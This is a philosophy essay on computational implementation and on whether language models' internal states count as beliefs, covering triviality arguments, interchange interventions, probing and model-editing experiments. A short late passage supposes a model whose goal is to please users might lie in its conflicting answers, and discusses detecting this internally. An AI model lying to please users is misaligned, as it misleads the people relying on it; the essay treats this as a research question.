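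Suppose we want a brick to realise a traffic light with the rules red → green, green → amber and amber → red. The brick lies in the morning sun from 10:00 to 10:04, and we do the following:

1. Record every total state that the brick goes through in each of the four minutes. Call these groups of states s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄. They don't overlap, because no state recurs.
2. Work out on paper what the traffic light would show in four steps: red, green, amber, red.
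3. Pair each group with a colour: s₁ with red, s₂ with green, s₃ with amber and s₄ with red.
4. Define "red" for the brick as being in s₁ or s₄, "green" as being in s₂ and "amber" as being in s₃.

During those four minutes, the brick goes from red to green to amber to red, as the rules require. We could equally have described it as a lamp that goes on and off, by calling s₁ and s₃ "on" and s₂ and s₄ "off". In both cases we had to know what the brick did before we could say what it was computing.

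*Triviality Arguments Reconsidered* points out that if computation requires only a mapping like this, and the right computation is enough for a mind, then buckets of water and possibly stones could have human mental states.

Putnam admitted that a brick can't realise an automaton whose inputs and outputs it lacks. But he argued that a system realises every automaton with the same input-output dependencies, whatever happens inside the system. Functionalism would then imply behaviourism. The patrol robot's three controllers would all have the same organisation, and a mid-level account would amount to a behavioural test.

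### Clocks, dials and records

Chalmers replies that the mapping has to cover what would have happened in other circumstances, as well as what did happen. If a cloud had covered the sun at 10:02, the brick might have cooled and entered a state that we never assigned to a colour. A real traffic light goes from green to amber whatever the weather. The mapping must also cover states that never came up. If the traffic light has a fault state in which it flashes amber until someone repairs it, the brick needs a state that would behave the same way, and our mapping doesn't include one.

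Chalmers then shows that Putnam could easily meet both demands. The object needs a clock, meaning any part that reliably goes through a long sequence of states, and a dial, meaning any part that stays at whatever setting it is given, such as a mark scratched on a rock. Dial setting 1 can stand for starting at red and setting 2 for starting in the fault state, while the clock counts the steps. Then "setting 1, third tick" counts as amber, and "setting 2" counts as flashing at every tick. Every transition is now reliable, so any object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that takes no inputs.

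Chalmers doesn't think this threatens functionalism. He concludes that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind, since they can only follow a fixed path that ends in a loop. A wind-up toy could go through the same sequence of states as a person, but it could not have responded if things had gone differently.

Automata with inputs are harder to imitate, because each state must lead to the right next state for every input. According to Chalmers, an object can still do this easily if it also keeps a record of all its inputs. Each record then corresponds to exactly one state of the automaton, the state it would be in after those inputs. So a system with a dial, a record and the right outputs implements every automaton with the same dependencies between inputs and outputs. In one of his examples, a machine works out whether each number it receives is prime and outputs 0 in either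 case. A machine that always outputs 0 and does no arithmetic would implement the same automaton, as long as it had a dial and recorded the numbers.

The table controller already keeps such a record. The register controller has 25 states, one for each pair of numbers in its registers. Some sequence of signals leads to each state, so we don't need the dial. We can sort the records into 25 groups, and whatever signal arrives next, the updated record will belong to the right group. Our earlier trick with the table therefore didn't work by chance, and requiring the right counterfactuals does not rule it out.

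Chalmers mentions another argument for the same conclusion. Any two finite automata with the same input-output dependencies implement a common, simpler automaton with those dependencies. If the extra structure of a more complicated automaton is irrelevant, then systems with the same behaviour must have the same mental states. A functionalist can avoid this conclusion by denying either that the extra structure is irrelevant or that minds depend on automata of this kind. Chalmers takes the second option.

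### Parts that can vary separately

What is missing from a finite automaton is any structure within its states. Chalmers therefore introduces combinatorial-state automata, whose states are lists of values, with a separate rule for how each value changes. The register controller's state is a list of two numbers:

[charger, target].

The new charger number depends on the old charger number and the signal, and the new target number depends on both old numbers and the signal. To implement this automaton, a system must have a distinct physical region for each number, and the rules must hold for every combination of values the regions could have.

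A single record of past signals has no such regions, but we can try to supply them. Suppose we give the table controller two copies of its record, a "charger copy" and a "target copy". The controller adds each new signal to both copies and uses the target copy to look up its moves. We classify each copy by the number that the register it is named after would hold. In ordinary use, everything matches.

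Suppose the robot last saw the charger in bay 2, and an engineer replaces the charger copy with the record from a run in which it last saw the charger in bay 4. When the battery runs low, the register controller would copy the 4 into its target register and drive to bay 4. The modified table controller still drives to bay 2, because the charger copy has no effect on anything. By Chalmers's definition, the modified table controller does not implement the register controller's automaton.

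We could avoid this problem if, each second, both copies took in the whole contents of both copies, along with the new signal. However the engineer mixed them, the next contents would show what had been in each, so we could sort them correctly. But the copies would roughly double in length every second, and after a hundred seconds they would be more than 10³⁰ times their original length. With three parts, as in Chalmers's example, the factor is about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Chalmers concludes that no physically possible system could be a false implementation of this kind, though it still bothers him that one is logically possible. He suggests requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, or requiring each part to be causally relevant, but leaves the details open.

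The definition excludes bricks, walls and practical lookup tables, but some philosophers think it is still the wrong one. Brown, in *Combinatorial-State Automata and Models of Computation*, objects that these automata don't represent algorithms clearly and can perform any computation in a single step. The rule for each value can be any function of the whole list, so one transition could sort a thousand names. Distinguishing bubble sort from merge sort requires further restrictions on the rules.

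Bishop (2002) argues in *Counterfactuals cannot count* that over a finite time every open system at least implements the trace of an automaton, meaning the states it goes through on one particular run. If a mind depended only on the trace, Putnam's problem would return. The idea that only the trace matters has some appeal for consciousness. Chalmers himself mentions Tim Maudlin's question of how blocking an unused connection could take away someone's experience. The idea has much less appeal for belief. A robot that believes the charger is in bay 2 would go there if its battery ran low, and this is part of having the belief even if the battery stays full all day.

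### How freely must the parts mix?

Godfrey-Smith, in *Online Papers*, describes his article *Triviality Arguments Against Functionalism* (2009) as a study of arguments that functional descriptions either apply trivially to any complex system or merely describe behaviour. He also extends these arguments, and he and Chalmers disagree about, among other things, how freely the parts of a system must be able to mix.

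Many different physical states may count as the charger part holding a 2, and many others as the target part holding a 5. On Chalmers's strict reading, every state of the first kind must work properly with every state of the second. Godfrey-Smith thinks functionalists can't demand this much, because real systems age. A brain might stop working if one region returned to its childhood condition while the rest stayed old, but this wouldn't show that the brain had never had the right organisation.

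The strict requirement seems to exclude some genuine cases, but relaxing it to cover only the combinations that could come up in normal use lets the lookup table back in. The table controller with two copies then passes, because its copies disagree only when someone tampers with them. It doesn't need an astronomical amount of memory beyond what the table already needed.

Godfrey-Smith thinks functionalists can resist the triviality arguments, but only if they revise a popular view about how independent functional descriptions are of physical details. If he is right, they have to put some limits on which physical states can be grouped together as filling one role. They can then keep multiple realisability in a weaker form. A register made of relays and one made of transistors can both hold a 2, but a collection of unrelated states that we picked out afterwards might not.

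### Swapping activity between two runs

Researchers who study neural networks use the engineer's trick of replacing one part's contents as an experimental method. They can record and change the activity of every unit in a network, which nobody can do with a brain. To test whether a network follows a certain algorithm, a researcher first aligns each variable in the algorithm with some part of the network. She then performs an interchange intervention, in which she runs the network on two different inputs and copies the activity of one part from one run into the other. If the alignment is right, the network's output should change exactly as the algorithm's would if she copied the value of the corresponding variable.

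Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use this idea to define implementation. Let L be a detailed causal model of the network, H the proposed algorithm, and i an intervention on L. Let ω(i) be the matching intervention on H, and let τ translate states of the network into states of the algorithm. The requirement is that

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

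for every intervention i that ω covers. In other words, it makes no difference whether we change the network and translate the result, or make the matching change to the algorithm and run that. When this holds, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

We can now work out what a swap should do to the patrol robot's network controller, if it really does what the register controller does. In the base run, the robot has just passed the charger in bay 2 on its way to bay 5, so the registers would hold charger 2 and target 5. In the source run, it has just passed the charger in bay 4 on its way to bay 1, so they would hold charger 4 and target 1. The battery is fine in both. We copy what we take to be the charger part of the network's activity from the source run into the base run, and then send a signal that the robot is in bay 3 and there is no charger there. The register controller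 predicts these moves:

| Battery in the new signal | No swap | Only the charger number swapped | Both numbers swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | left | right | right |
| Not low | right | right | left |

If the battery is low and the robot turns right, the swap has changed where it goes to recharge. But swapping both numbers would have the same effect, so this doesn't show that we found the charger part alone. To check that, we look at the signal when the battery is good. The robot should keep going right, towards bay 5, and if it turns left, we must have changed the target as well. A researcher would repeat this with thousands of pairs of runs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the proportion of swaps after which the network does what the algorithm predicts.

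We may not be able to find the charger part by looking at single units. Suppose one unit holds the sum of the two numbers and another holds the charger number minus the target number. The two units have the values (7, −3) in the base run and (5, 3) in the source run. If we copy only the sum unit, we get (5, −3), which means charger 1 and target 4, but neither run had that charger number or that target number. We should instead copy half the total of the two units, which is the charger number. This gives (9, −1), or charger 4 and target 5, as intended.

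To do this, we recode the activity into new coordinates, make the swap, and then convert back. The recoding, called an alignment map, must be reversible. In this example, a rotation and a change of scale are enough. Distributed alignment search finds such maps automatically by adjusting a rotation until the network's outputs after many swaps match the algorithm's predictions.

Geiger and colleagues give an example from a task that psychologists use with children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of pictures and judges whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching pictures or neither does. An obvious algorithm compares the pictures in each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers could not align this algorithm's variables with any sets of units in a network that had learned the task, but they could after rotating the network's activation space.

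### When the map does the work

Once we allow recoding, we have to decide how much to allow. Geiger and colleagues describe a small circuit for the picture task that computes the final answer in one step from all four pictures. Another part of the circuit compares the first pair, but nothing uses the result. If we recode the two parts together, we can extract a comparison of the second pair, and the circuit then counts as following the obvious two-stage algorithm. The idle part counts as contributing to the answer, much as the idle charger copy did on the relaxed reading of Chalmers's definition.

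Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this problem is completely general. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- There are at most countably many possible inputs, as there are with finite strings of text.
- Different inputs always produce different activity in every layer of the network.
- In every layer, some pattern of activity would lead to each possible output.
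- The network has enough units, in enough layers, to lay out the algorithm's variables in order and have at least one unit left over in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer to every input.

If all of these hold, and alignment maps can be as complicated as we like, then every algorithm for the task is a causal abstraction of the network, at least for swaps of values that actual inputs can produce. The assumption about different inputs plays the same role as Chalmers's record. Since the activity in each layer identifies the input, a complicated enough map can compute the values of the algorithm's variables and give each variable its own coordinate. After a swap, the map can convert the new coordinates into activity that makes the later layers produce the predicted answer.

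A network controller that forgot old signals would not satisfy this assumption. But if a controller remembered everything and met the other conditions, we could align it with either the register program or a program that searches back through its record every second, and the swaps would work perfectly in both cases.

The theorem shows only that such maps exist, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train them. They first used a small network that had learned the picture task, with lists of numbers in place of pictures. When they allowed only rotations as maps, the two-stage algorithm fitted the early layers well but the third layer much worse, which would suggest that the third layer no longer contained the separate comparisons. When they used a ten-layer reversible neural network as the map, the algorithm fitted every layer almost perfectly. They even reached more than 80% accuracy on an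 untrained network with random weights.

They had less success with an algorithm that copies the first item and then computes the answer in one step. Accuracy stayed around 50% with every kind of map, although further experiments suggested that the information was there and the map was too small to use it.

They then tested language models on sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order of the names. The models came from the Pythia family and had between 31 million and 410 million parameters. Only the larger ones learned the task, but the complex maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with models of every size before any training. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, yet an eight-layer map gave almost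 perfect results throughout training. Rotations gave nearly perfect results only when the model was fully trained, and their results followed the model's ability much more closely.

These experiments are in one way more worrying than the theorem. The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, but an untrained language model cannot work out who received the mango. When it gives the right answers after a swap, much of the skill must come from the map. Chalmers could worry less about his false implementations because they would grow larger than the universe, but Sutter and colleagues produced theirs with ordinary computers.

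More encouragingly, when Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. The map seems to have depended on the particular names used in training, and testing it on new names was enough to reveal this.

### What each restriction costs

Chalmers's requirement of distinct regions would rule out these maps, which mix the activity of a whole layer. In a neural network, only units, or separate groups of units, would count as variables. But this excludes too much. An ordinary computer with virtual memory could fail because, as Chalmers points out, it may keep moving a value from one place to another. The network that stores a sum and a difference would also fail, because its charger number is spread over two units. Yet we can change that number cleanly and predict every move that follows, so an engineer who wanted to send the robot to another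 bay would have no reason to care that it was spread out.

Allowing only linear maps, such as rotations, is more permissive. It resembles the suggestion that only natural groupings of states should count. Chalmers did not pursue that suggestion because he doubted that there is an objective line between natural and unnatural states, and whether something has a mind should be an objective matter. Requiring linearity does draw a definite line, and there is some reason to draw it there, since later parts of a network can easily read information stored linearly.

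But networks need not store everything this way. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, in which the direction of a pattern of activity stores the symbol and its size stores the symbol's position. If the patrol robot's network stored the charger's location like that, a search for rotations could miss it. Even linear maps may learn some of the task themselves, since Sutter and colleagues found that they sometimes score higher on it than the language model does.

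We could instead allow any map but penalise it for complexity. This is similar to Chalmers's idea of a uniform causal mechanism, because it disfavours long lists of special cases. But it is hard to say how much accuracy would justify a given amount of complexity. Researchers had the same argument about probes, small classifiers trained to read information from a network's activity, and Sutter and colleagues say it was never resolved.

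Other philosophers would accept only those mappings on which the parts of the system already represent the right things. This may be sensible for a mechanic or a programmer. It is less helpful to someone who wants to know whether the robot has a belief about the charger, because the organisation was supposed to establish, among other things, what the robot's states represent.

Geiger and colleagues prefer a weak definition of implementation. They accept that, with unlimited maps, a network implements a great many algorithms, but they argue that not all of them explain what it does. A good explanation should also let us predict what the system will do in new cases. If a child passes the picture task by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, she should also manage when arrows replace the faces, provided she can tell up from down. The drawback is that the right description depends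 partly on which new cases we care about. Someone who wants to predict a robot for three seconds needs much less from a description than someone who wants to know what it will do after further training.

That drawback seems acceptable for belief, since we expect a belief to guide its owner in situations that nobody listed in advance. This expectation also suggests a fair test for the network controller. We could train a rotation only on runs in which the robot saw the charger, then test it on runs in which the robot found an empty bay and had to move on to the next. If the rotation still works, the network keeps track of the charger in the same way however it got the information, as the register controller does. If it fails, the network may have no single state that plays this role, even though the robot makes all the right moves.

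## Which internal roles make a state a belief?

Suppose the test on the patrol robot's network controller succeeds, and a researcher finds the part of its activity that tracks the charger. This state stands for something and has effects, but it may still not be a belief, since the reading on a fuel gauge also does both. Most theories of what inner states represent start from these two conditions and differ in what they add.

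### Information and use

The information condition concerns a state's causes, and the use condition concerns its effects. On the information condition, as Chalmers puts it, a state represents X if it correlates with X under the relevant conditions, which might be those in which an animal evolved or a network learned. For example, some neurons in the visual system fire when there is an edge at a certain angle. On the use condition, roughly, a state represents X if it drives further processing and behaviour directed at X.

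Fred Dretske gave the information condition a strict form, as Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, explain. A state r carries the information that p only if

P(p | r) = 1

under certain background conditions. Other philosophers ask only that r make p more likely, so that P(p | r) > P(p). Suppose the charger spends equal time in each of the five bays, and the staff move it seldom enough that when the charger register holds 2, the charger is in bay 2 nine times out of ten. The register then raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.9. It carries information about the charger on the looser definition but not on Dretske's.

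A state needs to do more than carry information to count as a belief. The tread on the robot's tyres carries information about how far it has driven, but nothing in the controller responds to the tread, and the robot has no belief about its mileage. Use in guiding behaviour is not enough either, because a charger register that is stuck at 1 still guides the robot. Use also leaves open what a state represents. If a 2 in the register sends the robot to bay 2, the 2 might mean that the charger is there, or that the staff want the robot there. According to Chalmers, information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, while use works better for those but is often indeterminate, so theories increasingly combine the two.

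Beliefs can also be false, but on Dretske's strict definition a state carries the information that p only when p is certain, so it can never carry that information falsely. Dretske therefore let a state's content depend on the past. On his account, a state represents whatever it carried information about at the end of a learning period, and it can be wrong afterwards. An engineer could similarly say that the register's 2 means "bay 2" because of how the controller worked when she tested it, so it is mistaken if someone has since moved the charger to bay 4.

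The philosopher Harding, who applied the conditions of information and use to language models in 2023, added a separate requirement that misrepresentation be possible, because she thought representation should explain why a system succeeds and misrepresentation why it fails. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that neither explains anything by itself, so misrepresentation doesn't belong in a list of criteria for finding representations. Chalmers says any good theory of representation must allow for misrepresentation. None of them denies that beliefs can be false, and the patrol robot meets Harding's requirement whenever it drives to a bay where the charger no longer is.

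### From computation to a log of thoughts

In 1974, Lewis imagined that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, and asked how we could work out his beliefs, desires and meanings from that. Davidson had allowed himself only Karl's behaviour. In Chalmers's version of the problem for computers, which he calls computational interpretation, we are given a system's algorithm, its states and any relevant facts about its environment, and have to work out its attitudes. For a neural network, the computational facts include its weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history. Lewis admitted that interpreting Karl from complete information was not a real-life task, since nobody knows Karl's brain that well. The task is more realistic for a neural network, because engineers can read every number in it.

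Chalmers proposes "thought logging" as a concrete goal for this research. A thought logger would take the computational facts as input and produce a running list of the system's attitudes. For the register controller, we could write one in a few minutes. At one moment the log might contain:

- Judgement: the charger is in bay 2.
- Goal: be in bay 5.

After a low-battery signal, the goal would change to bay 2, but the judgement would stay the same. Interpreting the log requires knowing which register plays which role, and we don't know this for most neural networks.

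A complete log is impossible even in principle if anyone who believes p also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers suggests logging only active judgements, not stored beliefs. In a neural network, the active judgements would be in the activations and the stored beliefs in the weights.

The log also has to contain whole propositions. If we learn only that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a system, we can't tell whether it represents killing humans or not killing them. Most probes look for one proposition that the researcher chose beforehand, but Feng and colleagues (2024) have begun to develop a more flexible method. They trained one probe to find people's names in a network's activity and another to find countries, then used a "binding" probe to work out which name went with which country. This let them recover, for example, the proposition that Greg lives in Italy. The reasoning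 that a model writes out before its answer is already in sentences, but it is often an inaccurate or incomplete account of what produced the answer.

### A board inside the network

The best-known evidence that a network has states meeting both conditions comes from the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network built like a language model on lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or any description of the board. It learned to produce mostly legal moves. The researchers then trained probes to predict from the network's activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the probes had an error rate of 1.7%, or about one square per board.

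This shows that the activity carries information about the board, but Goldstein and Levinstein describe how the network might still not represent it. A clever probe could recover the list of moves from the activity, learn the rules of Othello during its own training, and work out the board by itself. The board would then be in the probe and not in the network. (The complex alignment maps in Sutter and colleagues' experiments on untrained models did something similar.)

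To rule this out, Li and colleagues altered the network's activity so that, according to the probe, a square changed colour. The network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. This worked even for boards that no legal sequence of moves could produce, so the network can't have been recalling games from its training. In a separate test, they removed from the training data all games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, and the network did equally well on those games.

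The probes are therefore evidence that the network carries information about the board, and the alterations are evidence that it uses that information. But it uses the information only to predict the next move. Goldstein and Levinstein also point out that the rules of Othello are rather like a grammar, allowing some sequences and not others, so a model of the board may be a poor guide to whether a network can model physical causes. They mention later work by Lin and colleagues (2024), which found that some of the network's skill comes from a collection of rules of thumb that operate alongside its model of the board.

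An experiment by Shai and colleagues (2024) is closer to the patrol robot's situation, because the network had to keep track of something it could not observe. They trained networks on strings produced by a process with hidden states. An ideal observer would assign a probability to each hidden state and update these probabilities after every symbol. Shai and colleagues found that the network's activity had the same geometrical arrangement as these probabilities, even when that arrangement was a fractal. This is evidence that the network contains information in a form that resembles degrees of belief, but it doesn't by itself show which of the network's later computations depend on that arrangement.

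### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Meng and colleagues (2022) worked in the opposite direction, starting from an answer and looking for the state that produces it. As Chalmers describes their method, they gave the language model GPT-J the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris". They corrupted the activity for "The Eiffel Tower" until the model no longer produced "Paris", then restored the original activity in one place at a time to see where this brought "Paris" back. Certain activity in a middle layer mattered most, apart from activity at the last step before the output, which one would expect to matter.

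They also edited that layer so that the model completed the original sentence with "Rome" instead. Its answers to some related questions changed as well. For example, it would advise someone who wanted to see the Eiffel Tower to fly to Rome. This is what we would expect if the edit had changed something like a belief, since a belief affects more than the sentence that expresses it.

Later researchers found that the edit did not spread as far as a belief should. When they gave the edited model "Rome has a tower called", it didn't produce "the Eiffel Tower". The method was also sensitive to particular words, and treated "cheese" and "fromage" separately. So the experiment gives some evidence that the model uses the state, but inconsistently. It gives no evidence about whether the state carries information about where things are, because the original researchers identified the state only by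 its effects and didn't check whether it varied with those locations.

The edit may not be what causes the failure to reverse the fact. Berglund and colleagues found that language models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" fail to learn "B is A", so unedited facts may also be stored in only one direction. People have a milder version of this problem when they learn vocabulary from one side of a flashcard. We don't conclude that they have no belief about what the word means, though we might hesitate if they couldn't use what they had learned in any other way.

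The separate treatment of "cheese" and "fromage" also may not generalize to other language models. Goldstein and Levinstein cite more recent work that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, turns an input into an output. The same internal features represented the same concepts in English, French and Chinese, and language-specific parts handled only the final translation. The model also combined separately stored facts to answer questions that needed several steps. Combining facts is an important part of a belief's role, and neither the Othello network nor the edited model had shown it.

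### Four standards for a belief

Even a state that meets both conditions can fall well short of belief. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) ask what more a language model would need. They look for an internal way of marking sentences as true or false, or as more or less probable, that the model uses to work out its output. They reject the argument that a language model can't have beliefs because it only predicts the next word. Natural selection favoured our ancestors only for leaving descendants, but believing truths often helped them do that. Marking sentences as true might likewise help a model predict text.

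They propose four standards, which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* requires the marks to be mostly right on subjects where we expect the model to have true beliefs. This corresponds to the information condition. Herrmann and Levinstein choose truth over reasonableness because truth is easier to check and better explains why a model performs well. But accuracy on a particular set of sentences isn't enough. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes that distinguished true from false sentences very well, using sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", none of which contained a negation. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would give. It stayed low even when they trained the probes on some negated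 sentences. So what the probes had found coincided with truth only on the original sentences.

*Coherence* requires the marks to fit together. If they are probabilities, P(p) + P(not-p) should be 1, and "p and q" should never be more probable than p. Sentences with the same meaning, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", should get the same mark. The method should also work on combinations of sentences. The same probes failed this standard, because their readings changed erratically when the researchers rephrased sentences with negations. The probes of Burns and colleagues (2022), who had used coherence itself to find candidates for belief, failed it too. An advantage of their approach is that it doesn't require knowing the right answers. We don't know whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but a coherent model shouldn't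 assign a high probability to both. The drawback is that too many things are coherent, since the sentences that are true in a consistent novel fit together as well as those that are true in the real world.

*Uniformity* requires a network to mark truth the same way across subjects, so that a method developed on cities also works on numbers or plants. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that the direction in a network's activity that separated true from false differed between statements that a city is in a certain country and statements that it is not. Herrmann and Levinstein regard this as weak evidence against uniformity, and say it could be partly an effect of today's methods.

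Uniformity does not seem to be part of what makes a state a belief. The patrol robot's belief about the charger would still be a belief if the controller stored its other beliefs in a different format. Herrmann and Levinstein more or less agree, since they call the standard pragmatic and allow that a model that tracks truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense. Uniformity determines whether we can use a probe to discover beliefs on subjects where we don't already know the answers.

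*Use* requires the model to draw on the marks to produce its output, in the way appropriate to a belief. The imaginary clever probe for Othello would fail this standard, because it finds accurate information that the network never uses. To check for use, Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether statements such as "Paris is in France" were true, and altered the activity that seemed to mark them as true. If the model then tends to answer "false", that is evidence that it was using the marks.

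That is still a narrow test, because the model's task was to report on truth. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a better one, in which a user who wants to stay dry must choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple. If the model recommends the newspaper after we alter the activity that marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true, the state has guided practical advice. But testing whether a system uses a belief requires some idea of its goals, as functionalists would expect if beliefs and goals are defined together. A model with the goal of getting its user wet would need the same belief about umbrellas, and would use it to give the opposite advice.

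### States that many processes can use

In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, looked for states with a much wider range of effects. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, took inspiration from a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces the idea by contrasting the small part of human brain activity that we can describe, control and use for deliberate reasoning with activity such as that which keeps us upright. Dehaene and Naccache write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the reportable representations Gurnee and colleagues found in a language model lie in a band of intermediate layers.

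Once a representation of France is active there, the model can give the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers prevented the model from using this part of its activity, it still conversed fluently but lost its more demanding kinds of reasoning. These results are better evidence of use than the Othello experiment, because a single state contributes to many different tasks. They provide less evidence about information, and a representation of France isn't yet a belief about France. As Chalmers's example of killing humans shows, we can't tell from a list of active concepts which propositions a system accepts.

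Belief also shouldn't require this kind of availability. The model doesn't seem to need it to recall simple facts, and most people believe that Paris is the capital of France even though they rarely think about it. Wide availability is more plausibly a mark of an active judgement, the kind of state that Chalmers wants to put in his log. Whether it also has anything to do with consciousness is a separate question.

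### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, leave the inside of the network alone. They ask whether a single number, interpreted as a degree of belief, can predict how a model will answer many different questions about the same case. They used 500 cases in each of three areas:

- Does this patient have chronic kidney disease?
- Is this player the werewolf, in a game where one player secretly eliminates the others?
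- Which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result?

The model received sixteen different prompts for each case. In three, it had to estimate the probability of the event, in different formats. In the other thirteen, it had to make a decision, such as whether to test the patient. Some decisions had explicit stakes, for example whether to accept a bet that wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise. If p is the probability of disease, the bet is worth 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 points on average, so the model should accept if p is more than a third. Other prompts set the same threshold directly, or penalized a missed case twice as heavily as a false alarm.

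Let z be the model's degree of belief, between 0 and 1. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). Smolin and Wilder assume that, for each kind of decision,

odds of acting = e^α × (odds of z)^β,

where α and β are numbers that they estimate from the data, with β greater than 0. Suppose that e^α = 4 and β = 2. A model with z = 0.2 then has odds of 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, so it acts 20% of the time. At z = 1/3 it acts half the time, and at z = 0.6 it acts 90% of the time. A larger β makes the switch from refusing to acting more abrupt. The formula is deliberately simple, because a flexible enough formula could fit any behaviour at all, coherent or not.

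After estimating these numbers on some cases, Smolin and Wilder inferred z for new cases from the model's probability answers and used it to predict the decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the probability answers. They measured success by how often the predictions put two cases in the right order, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker models scored much lower. For the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of using all the other answers. The predictions remained accurate when the researchers estimated the formula in two of the areas and applied it to the third.

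They also compared the instructed threshold with the one implied by the model's decisions. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to act when the decision was framed as a bet. These framing effects largely disappeared in the strongest models, and GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to following the instructed thresholds. This makes it more natural to call z a degree of belief. If a model had only been reacting to the patient's age, its sixteen answers might still have risen and fallen together, but we would have little reason to expect it to switch at the right probability.

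On its own, the experiment is evidence only of behavioural coherence. The main scores compare a model's answers with one another and not with the facts, so a model that was consistently wrong about kidney disease could score just as well. The scores also do not show that any internal state corresponds to z. A lookup table with suitable entries would pass, as Blockhead passes every other behavioural test. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. But researchers can learn from their work what to look for inside a model. Someone could train a probe to read z from the activity, alter it, and see whether all sixteen answers change together, which would mean that the coherent behaviour has a common source.

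### What if the answers keep changing?

The results for strong models bear on what Goldstein and Levinstein consider potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. The objection is that a slight change in the wording of a question can produce a very different answer, and if what a model "believes" depends on how we ask, perhaps it doesn't believe anything.

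A model's changes of answer count against belief when it gives confident but conflicting answers to questions that mean the same thing. Some other changes do not. A person who thinks rain is about as likely as not might say "yes" today and "no" tomorrow without having changed their mind, and a model may vary in the same way, since chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. A change also doesn't count against belief if the new prompt contains new evidence.

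Unreliable answers don't rule out belief altogether, because, as Chalmers points out, unreliability varies from one subject to another. Where a model always gives the correct answer, this suggests a true belief, and where it always gives the same wrong answer, a false one. It seems to lack a stable belief only where its answers depend on the prompt. For these cases Chalmers borrows Schwitzgebel's idea of "in-between believing", which was meant for people who neither clearly believe something nor clearly don't. This seems right, since someone who mixes up the planets can still have beliefs about their own address.

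Goldstein and Levinstein suggest a bolder reply, that every conversation creates a separate agent. A model that writes poetry for one user and plays chess with another would then be two agents, and we could explain each agent's behavior by its own beliefs and goals. Alternatively, they say, a model might have stable beliefs but not always express them. If its underlying goal is to please the user, its conflicting answers could be lies.

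The idea that the model is lying needs independent support, because otherwise people could use it to defend any attribution of belief against any evidence. Researchers can test the idea by looking inside the model. If the model is lying, whatever internally marks the sentence as true or false should stay the same while the answer changes. If the mark changes with the answer, the model has no stable belief that it could be hiding.

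Smolin and Wilder tested something close to the idea of separate agents. They had two models, one from the Gemma family and one from DeepSeek, reason several times about the same case without settling on a probability. They then collected several independent estimates of the event's probability from each piece of reasoning. In each area, they used 30 cases and collected 750 answers from each model. About half of the variation among the answers to a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Answers that followed the same piece of reasoning usually predicted one another better than they predicted answers that followed a different piece, but answers from different pieces still agreed a good deal.

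Some of the beliefs are common to every conversation, presumably because they come from the weights, while others form as the model reasons and disappear when the conversation ends. It would therefore be too simple to assign them all to the model or all to the conversation. These results come only from outputs, so they are again evidence of behavioural coherence, not of information or use.

The philosopher Grace Helton's work raises nearly the opposite worry, that a model's beliefs might be too stable. Helton argues that we have a belief only if we ought to revise it in response to strong evidence, and that we ought to do so only if we can. A deployed model's weights normally don't change, so it may seem unable to revise anything. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model can learn from the text it is given. New evidence from a user changes the model's activations and answers, but not its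 weights. On Helton's view, the model could then have active judgements but perhaps no stored beliefs. That would be an odd result for a system whose apparent knowledge is nearly all in its weights, and it may be a reason to require less of stored beliefs than Helton does.

### Could the belief belong to a character?

If we ask a language model to write as a medieval astronomer, it will write that the sun goes round the earth, draw sensible conclusions from this and defend it against objections. Its behaviour may be fully coherent within that conversation. But the same model will give the next user the modern view, so it would be strange to say that the model believes the sun goes round the earth, though perhaps the astronomer it is playing does.

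One possibility is that the model works like a novelist, who can write convincing dialogue for a medieval astronomer without sharing his opinions. She relies on her own beliefs about what such a man would say. The states that guide the dialogue represent facts about medieval astronomers and are the novelist's beliefs, and the fictional astronomer has no beliefs.

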